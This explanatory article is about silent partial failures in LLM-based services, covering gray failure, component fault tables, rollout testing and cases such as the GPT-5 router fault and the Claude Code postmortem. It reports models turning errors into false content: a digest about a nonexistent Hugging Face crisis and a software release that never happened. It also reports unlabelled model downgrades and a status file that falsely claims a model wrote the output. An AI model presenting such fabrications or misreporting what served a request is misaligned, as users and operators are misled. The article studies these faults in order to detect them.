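# Silent partial failures in AI systems: quality loss that operational alerts miss

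## What a silent partial failure is

A silent partial failure happens when one component of a system works worse than it should, the system's behaviour suffers, and no alert fires. The system still accepts requests, replies at its usual speed and records no errors, but some of its replies are worse. This old problem in computing has become more pressing for people who run services on large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents), because an LLM that receives bad input still produces fluent text.

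### The path of a request

A hypothetical maker of accounting software runs a support assistant for its customers. The assistant answers 100,000 requests a day, 20 from each of 5,000 users. One user asks how to cancel an invoice that a client has already paid.

The request first reaches a gateway, which checks that the user has an account, and then a router, which chooses the model and the pool of servers. In the next stage, called retrieval, an embedding service converts the question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, a vector database finds the help pages whose numbers are closest, and a re-ranking step puts the most relevant pages first. The harness, which is the software around the model, then combines the company's standing instructions, the help pages and the question into one prompt. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, and sampling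 code picks one. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete. Along the way, the model may call a tool, such as one that looks up the invoice's payment status. An output filter checks the finished text for anything the company does not want to send. The answer then goes back with a status code, a three-digit number that marks the outcome of the request, such as 200 for success or 500 for a server fault.

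Every part on that route is a component, and real services have more of them. The IEEE Computer Society's July 2026 description of a typical production system includes the pipelines that bring in data and the control software for routing, releasing changes and fallbacks. A fallback is a substitute source, model or value that lets a request succeed when the normal one fails. In *The Hidden Failure Modes of AI Systems (That Traditional Monitoring Misses)*, infrastructure specialist Sayali Patil (2026) describes an embedding service that slows down briefly, so the system retrieves fewer documents or uses old embeddings from a cache. The request completes, and every infrastructure reading stays in its healthy range. But the model has less to work with, so its answer is more likely to be wrong even though it reads as well as ever.

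### What the operators watch

Nobody can read 100,000 answers a day, so operators monitor metrics. Most of these are operational metrics, which measure whether the service runs: uptime (the share of time it is available), latency (how long a reply takes) and error rate (the share of requests that fail). *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's guidance for its reliability engineers, recommends that a team that can measure only four things choose latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the servers are). For each metric, operators set an alert threshold, the value at which someone is notified. An urgent notification, called a page, can wake an engineer at night.

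Operators keep alert thresholds well away from ordinary values because, as Google warns, engineers who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them and then miss the real one. Google's chapter tells teams never to alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security audits. Mattias Geniar, who runs the technical side of the monitoring company Oh Dear, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *The uptime questions every engineering leader should ask this week* (2026). He argues that if a company's error rate has stayed at 2% for a year, that rate is normal for the company and deserves an alert only when it moves drastically.

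This advice is sensible, but it means that a change small enough to pass for normal daily variation triggers no alert. Alerts also miss any change, however large, in a quantity that nobody measures. Answer quality often goes unmeasured because many organizations have no metric for it, such as the share of answers that a reviewer judges correct. In a 2025 survey by Pacific.ai, cited in TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business*, only 48% of respondents reported monitoring their live AI systems for accuracy, drift (a gradual decline in performance) and misuse.

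### A fault in numbers

On an ordinary day, 92% of the support assistant's answers are good. Then a fault hits 4% of requests. Perhaps one copy of the help-page index has stopped receiving updates. Of the requests it hits, only 60% get a good answer. The share of good answers across the whole service becomes

0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.9072,

or a little under 91%. Bad answers rise from 8,000 a day to 9,280. All 1,280 extra ones carry the status code 200 and arrive on time, so uptime, latency and error rate stay exactly where they were.

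An outright crash may well be better for users than the silent fault. If the faulty copy of the index crashed and its 4,000 daily requests all returned the code 500, the error rate would rise by four percentage points and somebody would probably be paged. If the repair took an hour, about 170 requests would fail. The silent fault does that much damage in a little over three hours, and then continues.

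A single wrong answer is not evidence of a fault, because the assistant gives 8,000 wrong answers on a normal day. The failure is the increase in that rate, and a user or engineer who looks at one bad answer usually cannot tell whether it is one of the usual 8,000 or one of the additional 1,280.

A service can also be weak without failing. Suppose the assistant had handled questions about foreign taxes badly since its launch because the company chose a model that couldn't answer them well. Every component would be working as well as it can, so the company would need a better model, not a repair.

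In the definition, "should" refers to what a component does when it works as its makers intended. A drop from last week's level is the most common sign that it doesn't, but a silent partial failure can occur without one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an account of eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates, describes a function that shipped with three wrong guesses about where to find a registry file. The component fell back to an unfiltered mode and stayed there for five days, while nobody read the log line that recorded the fallback. The function had never worked in production, so it had no earlier level to fall from, but this was still a silent partial failure because the function worked worse than its design called for.

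### Gray failure

Cloud engineers had a name for the underlying problem, gray failure, well before chatbots. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Gray Failure*, drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where most of them worked on or near the systems concerned. They argue that designers of reliable systems tend to assume a component either works or stops. Spare parts, automatic detection and restarts suit that assumption, but they help much less when a network switch drops a few packets at random or a disk becomes very slow. Huang and colleagues say from experience that this kind of fault causes most cloud incidents, though they publish no count.

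In one of their cases, a driver bug cut a virtual machine (a rented computer that exists in software) off from its network. The program that detects failures didn't use that network. It received a heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine was running, through another program on the same physical host, so it kept recording the machine as healthy until a customer reported the trouble. In one such incident, the machine's network traffic dropped off soon after it moved to a new host, and the detector recorded it as down only when the customer rebooted it.

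Huang and colleagues call this differential observability. Their model has a system, which provides a service; apps, meaning the programs or people that use it; and an observer inside the system, which gathers evidence about its health and on which automatic repair depends. Gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. It is one of four possible combinations:

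| | App finds no problem | App finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds no problem** | Healthy, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure; repair begins |

The definition also fits the support assistant if the users take the place of the apps and the operational alerts take the place of the observer. But gray failure requires somebody to notice the fault, and whether anybody does depends on where it occurs.

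Suppose the fault hits 4% of requests at random. A user who sends 20 requests a day has a chance of 1 − 0.96²⁰, about 56%, of meeting it on any given day, so it reaches roughly 2,800 of the 5,000 users daily. Huang and colleagues use the same formula to show why one bad switch among many can delay nearly every request that fans out across a data centre. Most of the answers the fault touches are still good, however. It adds about one bad answer per user every four days to the 1.6 a day that each user already gets, which hardly anyone could detect from their own screen. Now suppose the router always sends the same 200 users to the faulty index. Each of them gets 8 bad answers out of 20 and will surely notice by midday. The average for the whole service is identical in the two cases. In its account of the 2025 trouble with Anthropic's Claude models, the incident-management company Rootly raises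 the same uncertainty about whether a decline is general or confined to a few users.

A silent partial failure may not count as a gray failure if its effects are spread so thinly that no app detects a problem, and it is then harder to find.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how they end. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a small hidden fault, such as a memory leak, grows into gray failure and then into a complete breakdown, which the observer finally detects. An out-of-date index doesn't follow this course. It uses no extra memory and slows nothing down, and it could keep supplying old help pages for as long as the service exists.

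In *Gray Failure*, a conference talk on Azure, Li and Huang (2024) still presented undetected faults of this kind as the usual source of major cloud breakdowns.

### What AI adds

Ordinary software can return wrong results with a success code too. *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes a data pipeline at InMarket that produced audience counts for advertising campaigns. It ran for eleven days without an error while its counts were 40% wrong. An outside ad network had renamed one field in the data it sent, and a step that matched records by that field stopped finding matches. Google lists a success response with the wrong content as a type of error and says that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole service as a user would, can detect it.

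Such a test is hard to write for AI. Geniar recommends scripts that imitate a shopper by putting products in the basket, going to the checkout, and expecting a payment screen, which either appears or doesn't. But an AI's answer about a paid invoice has no single correct wording, and a wrong answer can share nearly all its words with a right one. Both come back with the same status code, at about the same speed and length, so telling them apart takes a person or system that understands the question.

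A faulty component also often passes on its errors in a form that looks healthy. A conventional program may crash when it receives malformed input. Machine-learning models raise no error when their input data shifts and keep producing predictions, only less accurate ones, according to TechTarget's *Data observability for AI helps curb poor model performance*. Language models can also turn bad input into plausible false content, as in an example from Wu. A logging bug saved an error page into a cache, so the language model downstream had error messages in its prompt where news items belonged. It wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". It differs from gray failure, in which the observer only lacks a signal, because the user receives false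 information.

### Three claims to test

The phrase "silent partial failure" in this sense comes from Patil's *Context decay, orchestration drift, and the rise of silent failures*, which VentureBeat published in April 2026. Patil names four patterns that standard monitoring will not catch, including silent partial failure and context degradation, in which a model works from stale or incomplete data. The separation between these two is a little artificial, since a stale index is also a component that underperforms without setting off an alert. Patil claims that silent partial failures cross no alert threshold, that they "surface first as user mistrust, not incident tickets", and that the erosion has gone on for weeks by the time of a postmortem, the written account of what happened in an incident, why, and what will change.

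Patil has more than six years of relevant experience with reliability and automation systems at Cisco and Splunk, according to her VentureBeat author page, *Sayali Patil*. But the article gives no counts, dates or company names. Her follow-up for the same outlet, *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently*, relies on an illustrative scenario, and she holds a patent on the type of testing that both pieces recommend. Her claims are best read as a practitioner's hypotheses.

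Alerts miss silent partial failures partly by definition, since a failure that sets off an alert isn't silent. The open empirical questions are how much damage a failure can do without crossing a sensible alert threshold, and whether an alert on a different metric would have caught it. At InMarket, an alert on audience counts probably would have caught the failure, because the counts collapsed.

The claim that mistrust comes before tickets is harder to check because few companies record mistrust. The evidence so far supports only a weaker claim, that people find these faults before machines do. InMarket learned of its problem from a client whose campaign was performing badly. In Wu's 22 incidents, a person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. However, Wu is both the operator and the main reader of that system, so the incidents don't separate a user's private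 doubt from an operator's incident report. Wu also selected only incidents in which the automated checks kept passing, which biases the 70% figure towards human discovery.

InMarket's failure lasted eleven days, a little short of weeks of erosion. The incidents Wu describes went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and for days at most in three of Wu's five classes of incident. Erosion lasting weeks is plainly possible but may not be typical. The longest cases are also the most likely to be missing from the record, because a failure that nobody has found yet has no postmortem. At 1,280 extra bad answers a day, the support assistant would give about 700 extra bad answers in 13 hours and nearly 77,000 in 60 days.

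## Listing how each component can get worse unnoticed

An out-of-date index is only one of the faults the support assistant could develop. To decide what to measure, its engineers need a list of the others, and they can make one by following a single request and asking at each component what could go wrong without stopping it. Aircraft and car makers have long drawn up such lists, under the name failure mode and effects analysis. For the question about the paid invoice, the list might look like this:

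| Component | Fault | Operational metrics | What the user sees | Cheapest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | A default value replaces a missing country | No change | Rules for the wrong country | Count of missing values, taken before the default goes in |
| Router | Hard questions go to a weaker model | Latency improves slightly | Quick, shallow answers | Share of requests that each model answers |
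| Retrieval | One copy of the index stops updating | No change | Directions for an old version of the product | A dated test page in every copy |
| Conversation history | Earlier turns vanish or mix with a stranger's | No change | Forgetfulness, or talk of somebody else's invoice | Turns sent against turns in the prompt |
| Model | Engineers store its numbers less precisely | Latency improves | A few more mistakes | The model's probabilities on fixed prompts |
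| Hardware | One processor calculates wrong values | No change | Odd answers from one server | One test prompt, sent to every server |
| Tool | It returns half the records and a success code | No change | "You have no such invoice" | Records returned against records that exist |
| Output filter | It removes too much | No change | A cut-off or empty reply | Text length before and after the filter |
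| Fallback | A substitute answers without a label | Error rate improves | A generic answer that looks normal | Count of fallback answers |

Some of these faults make the dashboard look better. Suppose replies normally take 3 seconds and a router fault sends 4% of requests to a small model that takes 1 second. Average latency falls to 0.96 × 3 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.92 seconds, and an operator who noticed the change would take it for an improvement.

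### Before the model

The harness puts facts from the user's account into the prompt, including the country, because the rules on cancelling a paid invoice vary by country. Suppose a new sign-up form stops sending the country for 4% of requests, and the code fills the gap with "United States", where 30% of users live. This default prevents the empty field from crashing the request, but 2.8% of requests, or 2,800 a day, now carry the wrong country. On a chart of users by country, the American share would rise from 30% to 32.8%, which an advertising campaign could also cause. The share of empty country fields would jump from zero to 4%. The two measurements take about the same effort, but the empty fields must be counted before the code fills them in.

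When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put a router in front of several models. VentureBeat described four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. Users soon posted examples of simple mistakes in maths and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the day before "the autoswitcher broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Because of the fault, some questions never reached the reasoning model.

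It is less clear whether this was a silent failure. In a version posted on Reddit and quoted by AINews, Altman wrote "we had a sev", engineers' slang for an incident with a severity grade. OpenAI evidently logged an incident, but Altman did not say whether an alarm or the complaints prompted it. The broken router also doesn't account for all the disappointment. Altman announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", the threshold for using reasoning on a question, and a badly placed boundary is a design choice rather than a breakdown. Axios adds that the non-reasoning model was not much of an advance.

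In a service like the support assistant, counting the requests each model answers would reveal within the hour a router that had stopped working. If 15% of requests normally go to the larger model, that is 625 an hour, and a drop to zero would be obvious without a statistical test. A router can also choose the right model but send the request to the wrong servers, as happened to some Claude requests in 2025. Catching that requires counting requests by server pool too.

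Retrieval is harder to watch because a vector database searches old pages just as fast as new ones. If the company moved its "cancel" button in March and one copy of the index stopped updating in February, users on that copy get clear directions to the button's old location. Many practitioners warn about this, but few offer data. Pandruju (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Break Where You Think*, argues that an apparent hallucination (a false statement the model made up) is often caused by another part of the system, such as retrieval returning outdated pages. Pandruju builds AI systems at Amazon Web Services, but the article contains no cases or counts. *The Six-Month Cliff*, a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends tracking the age of documents alongside latency, though age alone can mislead because some help pages stay correct for years. A more direct test is to write the current time into a dummy page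 every hour and then search for that page in each copy of the index. If a copy returns yesterday's time, it has stopped updating.

The harness must also supply the earlier turns of a conversation. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a fault at this point in their own software, which moves a conversation to a second model provider when the first one fails. Nearly all conversations stayed coherent when 5 ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once. The software kept every history in one shared store. Each process read the store, waited for the model to reply, and wrote its version back, overwriting anything other processes had written in the meantime, so the second model received pieces of other users' conversations. Every request returned 200, and only a benchmark for coherence over long conversations exposed the problem.

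This happened in a stress test against a simulated provider, so no customers were affected. A commercial gateway that keeps histories in a shared store would run the same risk, but the leaked pieces would be private. Numbering each turn and checking that the prompt contains turns 1 to *n* of one conversation would catch the fault. A milder bug at the same point later reduced the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by clearing earlier context.

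### The model and its servers

A large model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Engineers often quantise them, which means storing them in fewer bits to save memory and time. A 16-bit format can store 65,536 different values and an 8-bit format 256, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities the model calculates for the next fragment of text. The most likely fragment usually stays the same, but if "can" had a probability of 0.41 and "cannot" 0.40, a small change could reverse an answer about an invoice.

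The best counts on this come from people who run open models on their own machines. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 705 failure reports and traced 66 of them to quantisation or numerical calculation. The program crashed in 31 of those cases and kept running with wrong output in the other 35. There is much less evidence for hosted models. Pandey and Singh searched the bug trackers of three gateway projects and found many complaints about models getting worse, including suspicions that providers swap in rounded or smaller versions under load. None met their standard, which required a specific fault, a primary source and a known mechanism. This doesn't rule out that providers make such swaps, since an outsider can rarely see the mechanism.

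An operator who controls the servers can check precision without judging any answers by saving the model's probabilities on a few hundred fixed prompts and comparing them after every change.

The tokenizer cuts text into the fragments a model reads and adds the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. In the data of Yu and colleagues, its failures are even more often silent: of 51 tokenizer defects, 41 gave wrong output and only 10 caused a crash. An exact check is possible, by comparing the fragments for a given sentence with those from the model maker's own tokenizer.

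The underlying hardware can also calculate wrong values without reporting an error. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing data at Facebook to a single processor core that gave the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156. A program was using this calculation to find the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported a few such cores per several thousand machines at Google. Both papers concern general-purpose processors, so their rates may not carry over to the chips that run language models.

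If one of the support assistant's 100 servers had a core like that, and it spoiled half of the answers that would have been good, the share of good answers would drop from 92% to 46% on that server but only to about 91.5% across the service. Sending the same test prompt to every server each hour, with random sampling switched off, and comparing the outputs would identify the bad server. The comparison needs some tolerance, because healthy servers also differ slightly in their numerical results, depending on which requests they process together.

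### Tools, filters and fallbacks

To answer the invoice question, the model may call the tool that looks up payment status. Suppose the tool returns at most 50 invoices and the client has 70. The tool sends 50 with a success code, the invoice in question isn't among them, and the assistant replies that no such invoice exists. The model can't detect that 20 are missing unless the tool also sends the total.

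Wu found a more extreme case while investigating a backup that kept failing. The operating system was blocking the diagnostic programs from reading the disk, so they returned nothing, and the software that collected their results recorded the empty output as normal. To fix this, Wu captured error messages separately and recorded "access denied" as a distinct result.

Tool calls can also be corrupted after they leave the model. A model may request several tools at once and send the requests in pieces, each numbered to show which call it belongs to. A bug in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, numbered every piece 0, so the receiving program joined the arguments of separate calls into one unusable string and saved it in the conversation history. An error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network fault. Pandey and Singh include the bug in their catalogue. Their abstract presents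 it as their own discovery, but the body of the paper traces it to a public bug report.

Other software handles the model's text after the model has finished. One of Wu's programs read the output by position, taking one line as the title and the next as the summary. Occasionally the model left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a row of separator characters for a title. In another incident, the agent saved notes under a file name that its runtime reserved for a special mode. In that mode the model replies with a bare acknowledgement when it has nothing to report, and the gateway deletes acknowledgements before sending. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although each component was working as designed. A filter that empties most replies is easy to spot by comparing their lengths before and after it.

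Fallbacks hide faults by design, which is acceptable only if their output is labeled as such. A weekly review job in the same system called a model to write the review. When the call failed, the job fell back to a simple line filter and sent out leftover headings as the review. Its status file still recorded that a model had written the text, because the code set that field whether or not the call succeeded. The output passed casual inspection for weeks.

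Commercial services use unlabelled fallbacks too, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says the company may reroute requests that resemble cyberattack work to the older GPT-5.2, and expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI still planned to add alerts for affected users.

ChatGPT subscribers reported a similar problem in August 2026. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted a server record showing that GPT-5.5 mini had answered a request for GPT-5.6 with extended thinking. The user had received no notice. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a second user reported that the interface still displayed "5.6 Sol used". A reply there, apparently from OpenAI staff, said that the team had improved the behaviour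 but that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models. Some of these downgrades may have been policy and others faults, and users had no way to tell which. Comparing the requested model with the served model detects both.

### When an error becomes a story

The invented Hugging Face crisis is the clearest case of what Wu calls "fail-plausible", an internal error that comes out as coherent but false text. It came about like this:

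1. Every night a job went through about 290 stored notes. It had a model pick out the signals in them, kept the results in a cache, and then asked a model to find connections across the whole set.
2. Some text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is not valid on its own. The code that was writing the request to the model failed on it and stopped midway.
3. The truncated request went to the adapter, the program that passes requests on to model providers. The adapter rejected it with the status code 400, which means a malformed request.
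4. A logging function wrote this error to standard output, the channel through which a program hands over its results, although a separate channel exists for errors. The script that had called it saved everything on standard output as results. The cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
5. The final model call received those lines together with an instruction to find signals across fields. It produced a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
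6. The system delivered the analysis to the user as the usual digest.

Wu explains step 5 by saying that trouble at a platform is the most likely story to fit many error codes. That is plausible, but Wu doesn't report rerunning the prompt to see how often this happens. The instruction probably contributed too, since a model told to find signals is less likely to answer that there are none.

The fault was detectable in step 3, where the adapter returned a proper error code. An alert on rejected internal requests might have caught it that night. Step 4 then moved the error from where a machine could count it to where only a reader could recognise it. Wu's most important repair was therefore a single redirection that sends log lines to the error channel.

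The support assistant could fail in the same way. When overloaded, the search service might return "Temporarily unavailable, please retry later" in the field where a help page should be. A user who asks how to cancel a paid invoice would then read that cancellation is temporarily unavailable. The user has no reason to doubt this and comes back the next day, so nobody complains. Requiring every retrieved text to carry a valid page number would prevent this error.

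Wu lists four incidents under this heading, and some fit it better than others. One that matches the definition began when a system alert ended up in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions to change the computer's security settings. In another, the model saw a list of the day's research papers and announced a release of the user's own software that had never happened. No upstream error had occurred, since the list was accurate and only lacked a label saying where it came from. A third incident, the weekly review with the leftover headings, wasn't written by a model, and Wu concedes that fabrication doesn't need one. The range of possible fabrications does seem peculiar to language models, since a script can produce only the false output its author accidentally built in, while a model can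 make up a new story from any text that leaks into its prompt.

Wu also added instructions against fabrication to every job that calls a model, and reports that the targeted patterns fell by 53% to 92% in one job. The patterns were turns of phrase, such as long chains of cause and effect, so these figures measure style more directly than factual accuracy.

### What the catalogues count

Pandey and Singh offer an explanation for why gateways, the services that sit between many applications and many model providers, fail so quietly. Web infrastructure treats each request as independent, but a conversation depends on everything said before, so gateways have to track state with tools that weren't made for it. When that goes wrong, they pass on altered content. A gateway that drops half the conversation still replies on time with a success code, so no operational metric changes.

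The mechanism is convincing, but the paper has little evidence for its main conclusion, that the most severe failures are the silent ones. Three of the five failures in its catalogue are loud. In one of these, a counter of a customer's requests in progress didn't go down after errors, until the gateway refused all further requests from that customer. It's hard to see why this is less severe than a garbled tool call, and the paper has no measure of severity for comparing them. Pandey and Singh fairly point out that bug trackers, their source material, overrepresent loud failures because those are the ones people notice and report.

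The same caution applies to the study by Yu and colleagues. One of its findings puts "generation quality anomalies", meaning incoherent, repetitive or inaccurate text, at 33.9% (239 of 705 reports). But that figure covers a wider class that also includes trouble while fine-tuning a model (training it further on one's own data). Anomalies in generated text alone account for 225 reports, or 31.9%. Crashes account for 61.1%.

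The 705 are public bug reports that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models filed before 23 April 2025. The researchers picked them out of 5,302 by searching for words such as "crash", "fail" and "incorrect" and then reading the candidates. The one-third figure is therefore the share of bad output among the problems that people running their own models thought worth reporting, not among all answers or among failures in live services. Most of the bad output was also obvious, with 94 reports of meaningless text and 46 of endless repetition. A small decline, such as good answers falling from 92% to 91%, is unlikely to prompt a bug report.

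The study is more useful on causes. Of the 239 reports in the wider class, 67 came from mismatched software versions and similar incompatibilities, 63 from wrong settings, 41 from the tokenizer and 35 from numerical errors. Most of these faults were in the software and settings around the model, which gives Pandruju's argument some support, at least for people who assemble their own systems.

### A fixed model in a changing world

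A model can also get worse while every component stays exactly as it was, because the world its training data described has moved on. The standard citation here is Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They took 32 sets of dated records: 15 on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, 4 on waiting times at hospital clinics and 2 on the weather in Basel. On each they tried four common types of prediction model, from a simple linear one to a small neural network, which made 128 pairs. They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, a model learned from one year of data up to a random date and then made predictions for a random later date. The measure was the relative error

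E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where t₀ is the date of training, dT is the model's age in days, and MSE is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

In 91% of the pairs, the models got worse with age. Some declined slowly, while others held steady and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year before it broke down, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other pairs, the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed the change.

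Vela and colleagues excluded data with sudden jumps, and they conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which changes in the data may trigger but can't fully explain. That goes slightly too far, because a fixed model has the same expected error on any two samples from the same unchanging process. Something in the data must have shifted, if only with the seasons. Their results do support a narrower, more practical claim, that the shift can be too subtle to see in a plot of the data and that the damage it does depends on the model.

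The 91% claim became broader as others repeated it. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), from a company that sells monitoring software, said that 91% of "their" models degraded, meaning those in the experiment. Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*, a nearly identical article, dropped "their". Later, tianpan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* said, without a source, that 91% of "production LLMs" drift within 90 days. This version can't be traced to Vela's paper for certain, but another post on the blog, tianpan.co (2026), cites "the MIT study" while describing a 90-day decline, and MIT is one of the institutions behind Vela's paper.

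The original study supports none of the additions. Vela and colleagues tested no language models and set no 90-day limit. They also don't state how much worse a model had to become to count among the 91%, so the figure may include very small declines. The mechanism still applies to language models. When the accounting company launches a new feature, users ask about it at once, and a model trained earlier has no information about it unless the help pages cover it. An easy sign to track is a rise in the number of questions for which retrieval finds no close match.

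The questions can also stay the same while the provider changes the model behind the name. The best-known study of this, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its computer programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

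Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. They tried numbers that weren't prime and concluded that the June version had merely switched from one habitual guess to the other. In the coding test, the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the test counted that code as failing to run without checking whether it was correct.

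Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added non-prime numbers. On the mixed test, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June, about what guessing would give. So GPT-4 did get worse at this task despite the objection, though by much less than the draft had reported. The formatting marks have no bearing on how well GPT-4 could program, but a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would still have seen that software stop working between March and June, even though the company had changed nothing.

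## Testing changes before release

Many silent faults begin with a deliberate change, such as a faster server setting or an edited prompt, so the team making the change has a chance to find the harm before customers do. Teams that build on language models mostly use the same checks, in roughly this order: they run an evaluation, remove one change at a time, have staff use the new version, release it to a small share of traffic, and wait before releasing it to everyone.

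### What each check can catch

Suppose the accounting company prepares a release of its support assistant with two changes. The re-ranking step becomes faster but passes fewer help pages to the model, and the standing instructions become shorter.

Evaluation comes first because it needs no users. The team runs the new release on test tasks and scores the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and running each one several times, because the output varies. Tasks the system already handles form a regression suite. The system should pass these nearly every time, so a drop in the pass rate means something broke. Anthropic also advises rerunning the suite whenever someone edits the files that steer an agent, and adding a task after every incident.

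An evaluation can't detect harm in behaviour that no task covers, and it easily misses small losses. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark and found that a score from a single run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores also depend on the test machines. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on a programming benchmark when engineers lifted the memory and processor limits. Some test tasks are themselves faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

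If the score drops, the team has to find out which change is responsible. Engineers do this by ablation, removing one change at a time and rerunning the evaluation. Suppose the shorter instructions no longer tell the model to admit when it has no relevant page. This does little harm if the model still has plenty of pages, and giving it fewer pages does little harm if it still admits to gaps, but together the two changes lead it to invent answers. Adding each change separately to the old version will produce good scores and miss the problem, while removing either one from the finished release will make the score recover. Ablation can miss the cause when either change does the full damage alone, because removing one leaves the other in place and the score barely moves.

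Next, employees use the new version for their own work. They can notice problems that no test covers, such as an irritating tone. But they aren't typical customers. Staff at the accounting company know where the "cancel" button is, so they may not notice outdated directions to it. They also often run an internal build with unfinished features switched on, where a bug in the public version may not appear.

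A staged rollout gives the release to a small share of traffic and widens it if nothing goes wrong. With 1% of users, 50 people would send about 1,000 requests a day to the new version. If it had the fault from the earlier example, which caused 1,280 extra bad answers a day across the whole service, those 50 people would get about 13 extra bad answers a day. The rollout limits the damage even if nobody notices the fault. A crash would show up at once in the error rate, but the 13 bad answers would be harder to notice. Somebody would have to grade the answers to find them, and they come on top of the usual 80, a number that typically varies by about 9 from day to day. An A/B test adds a comparison to the rollout by giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

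Finally, the team can hold the release at a small share of traffic for several days, which engineers call a soak period. This catches faults that take time to appear, such as a memory leak or a bug in conversations that a user resumes the next day. It misses faults that stay harmless until after the soak period ends. For example, if an index stops updating in February, the system still gives correct directions until a button moves in March.

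### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the decline to three changes in the software and settings around the model, all of which had gone through internal testing.

The earliest change was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. More thinking usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high, and some users then found that the model thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks and no very long waits. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and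 explained why in a message inside the product.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored high effort (and an even higher level for the later Opus 4.7). The tests had measured the loss in quality, but Anthropic judged that users would accept it in exchange for speed. Evaluations measure how much quality a setting loses, so they couldn't test that judgment, but an A/B test might have.

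The caching bug was an ordinary programming mistake with unusual effects. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model again on every turn. To make this cheaper, Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text and drop it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns to a long conversation after an hour, all of it has to be processed again, which counts against the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which resuming a conversation of 900,000 tokens (fragments of text) would use up a significant part of the allowance with one message.

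On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to make users' allowances last longer. When a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make the first request smaller, and then keep the full history again. Instead, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was deleted. The model went on editing code with no record of why it had started, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances drained faster than expected.

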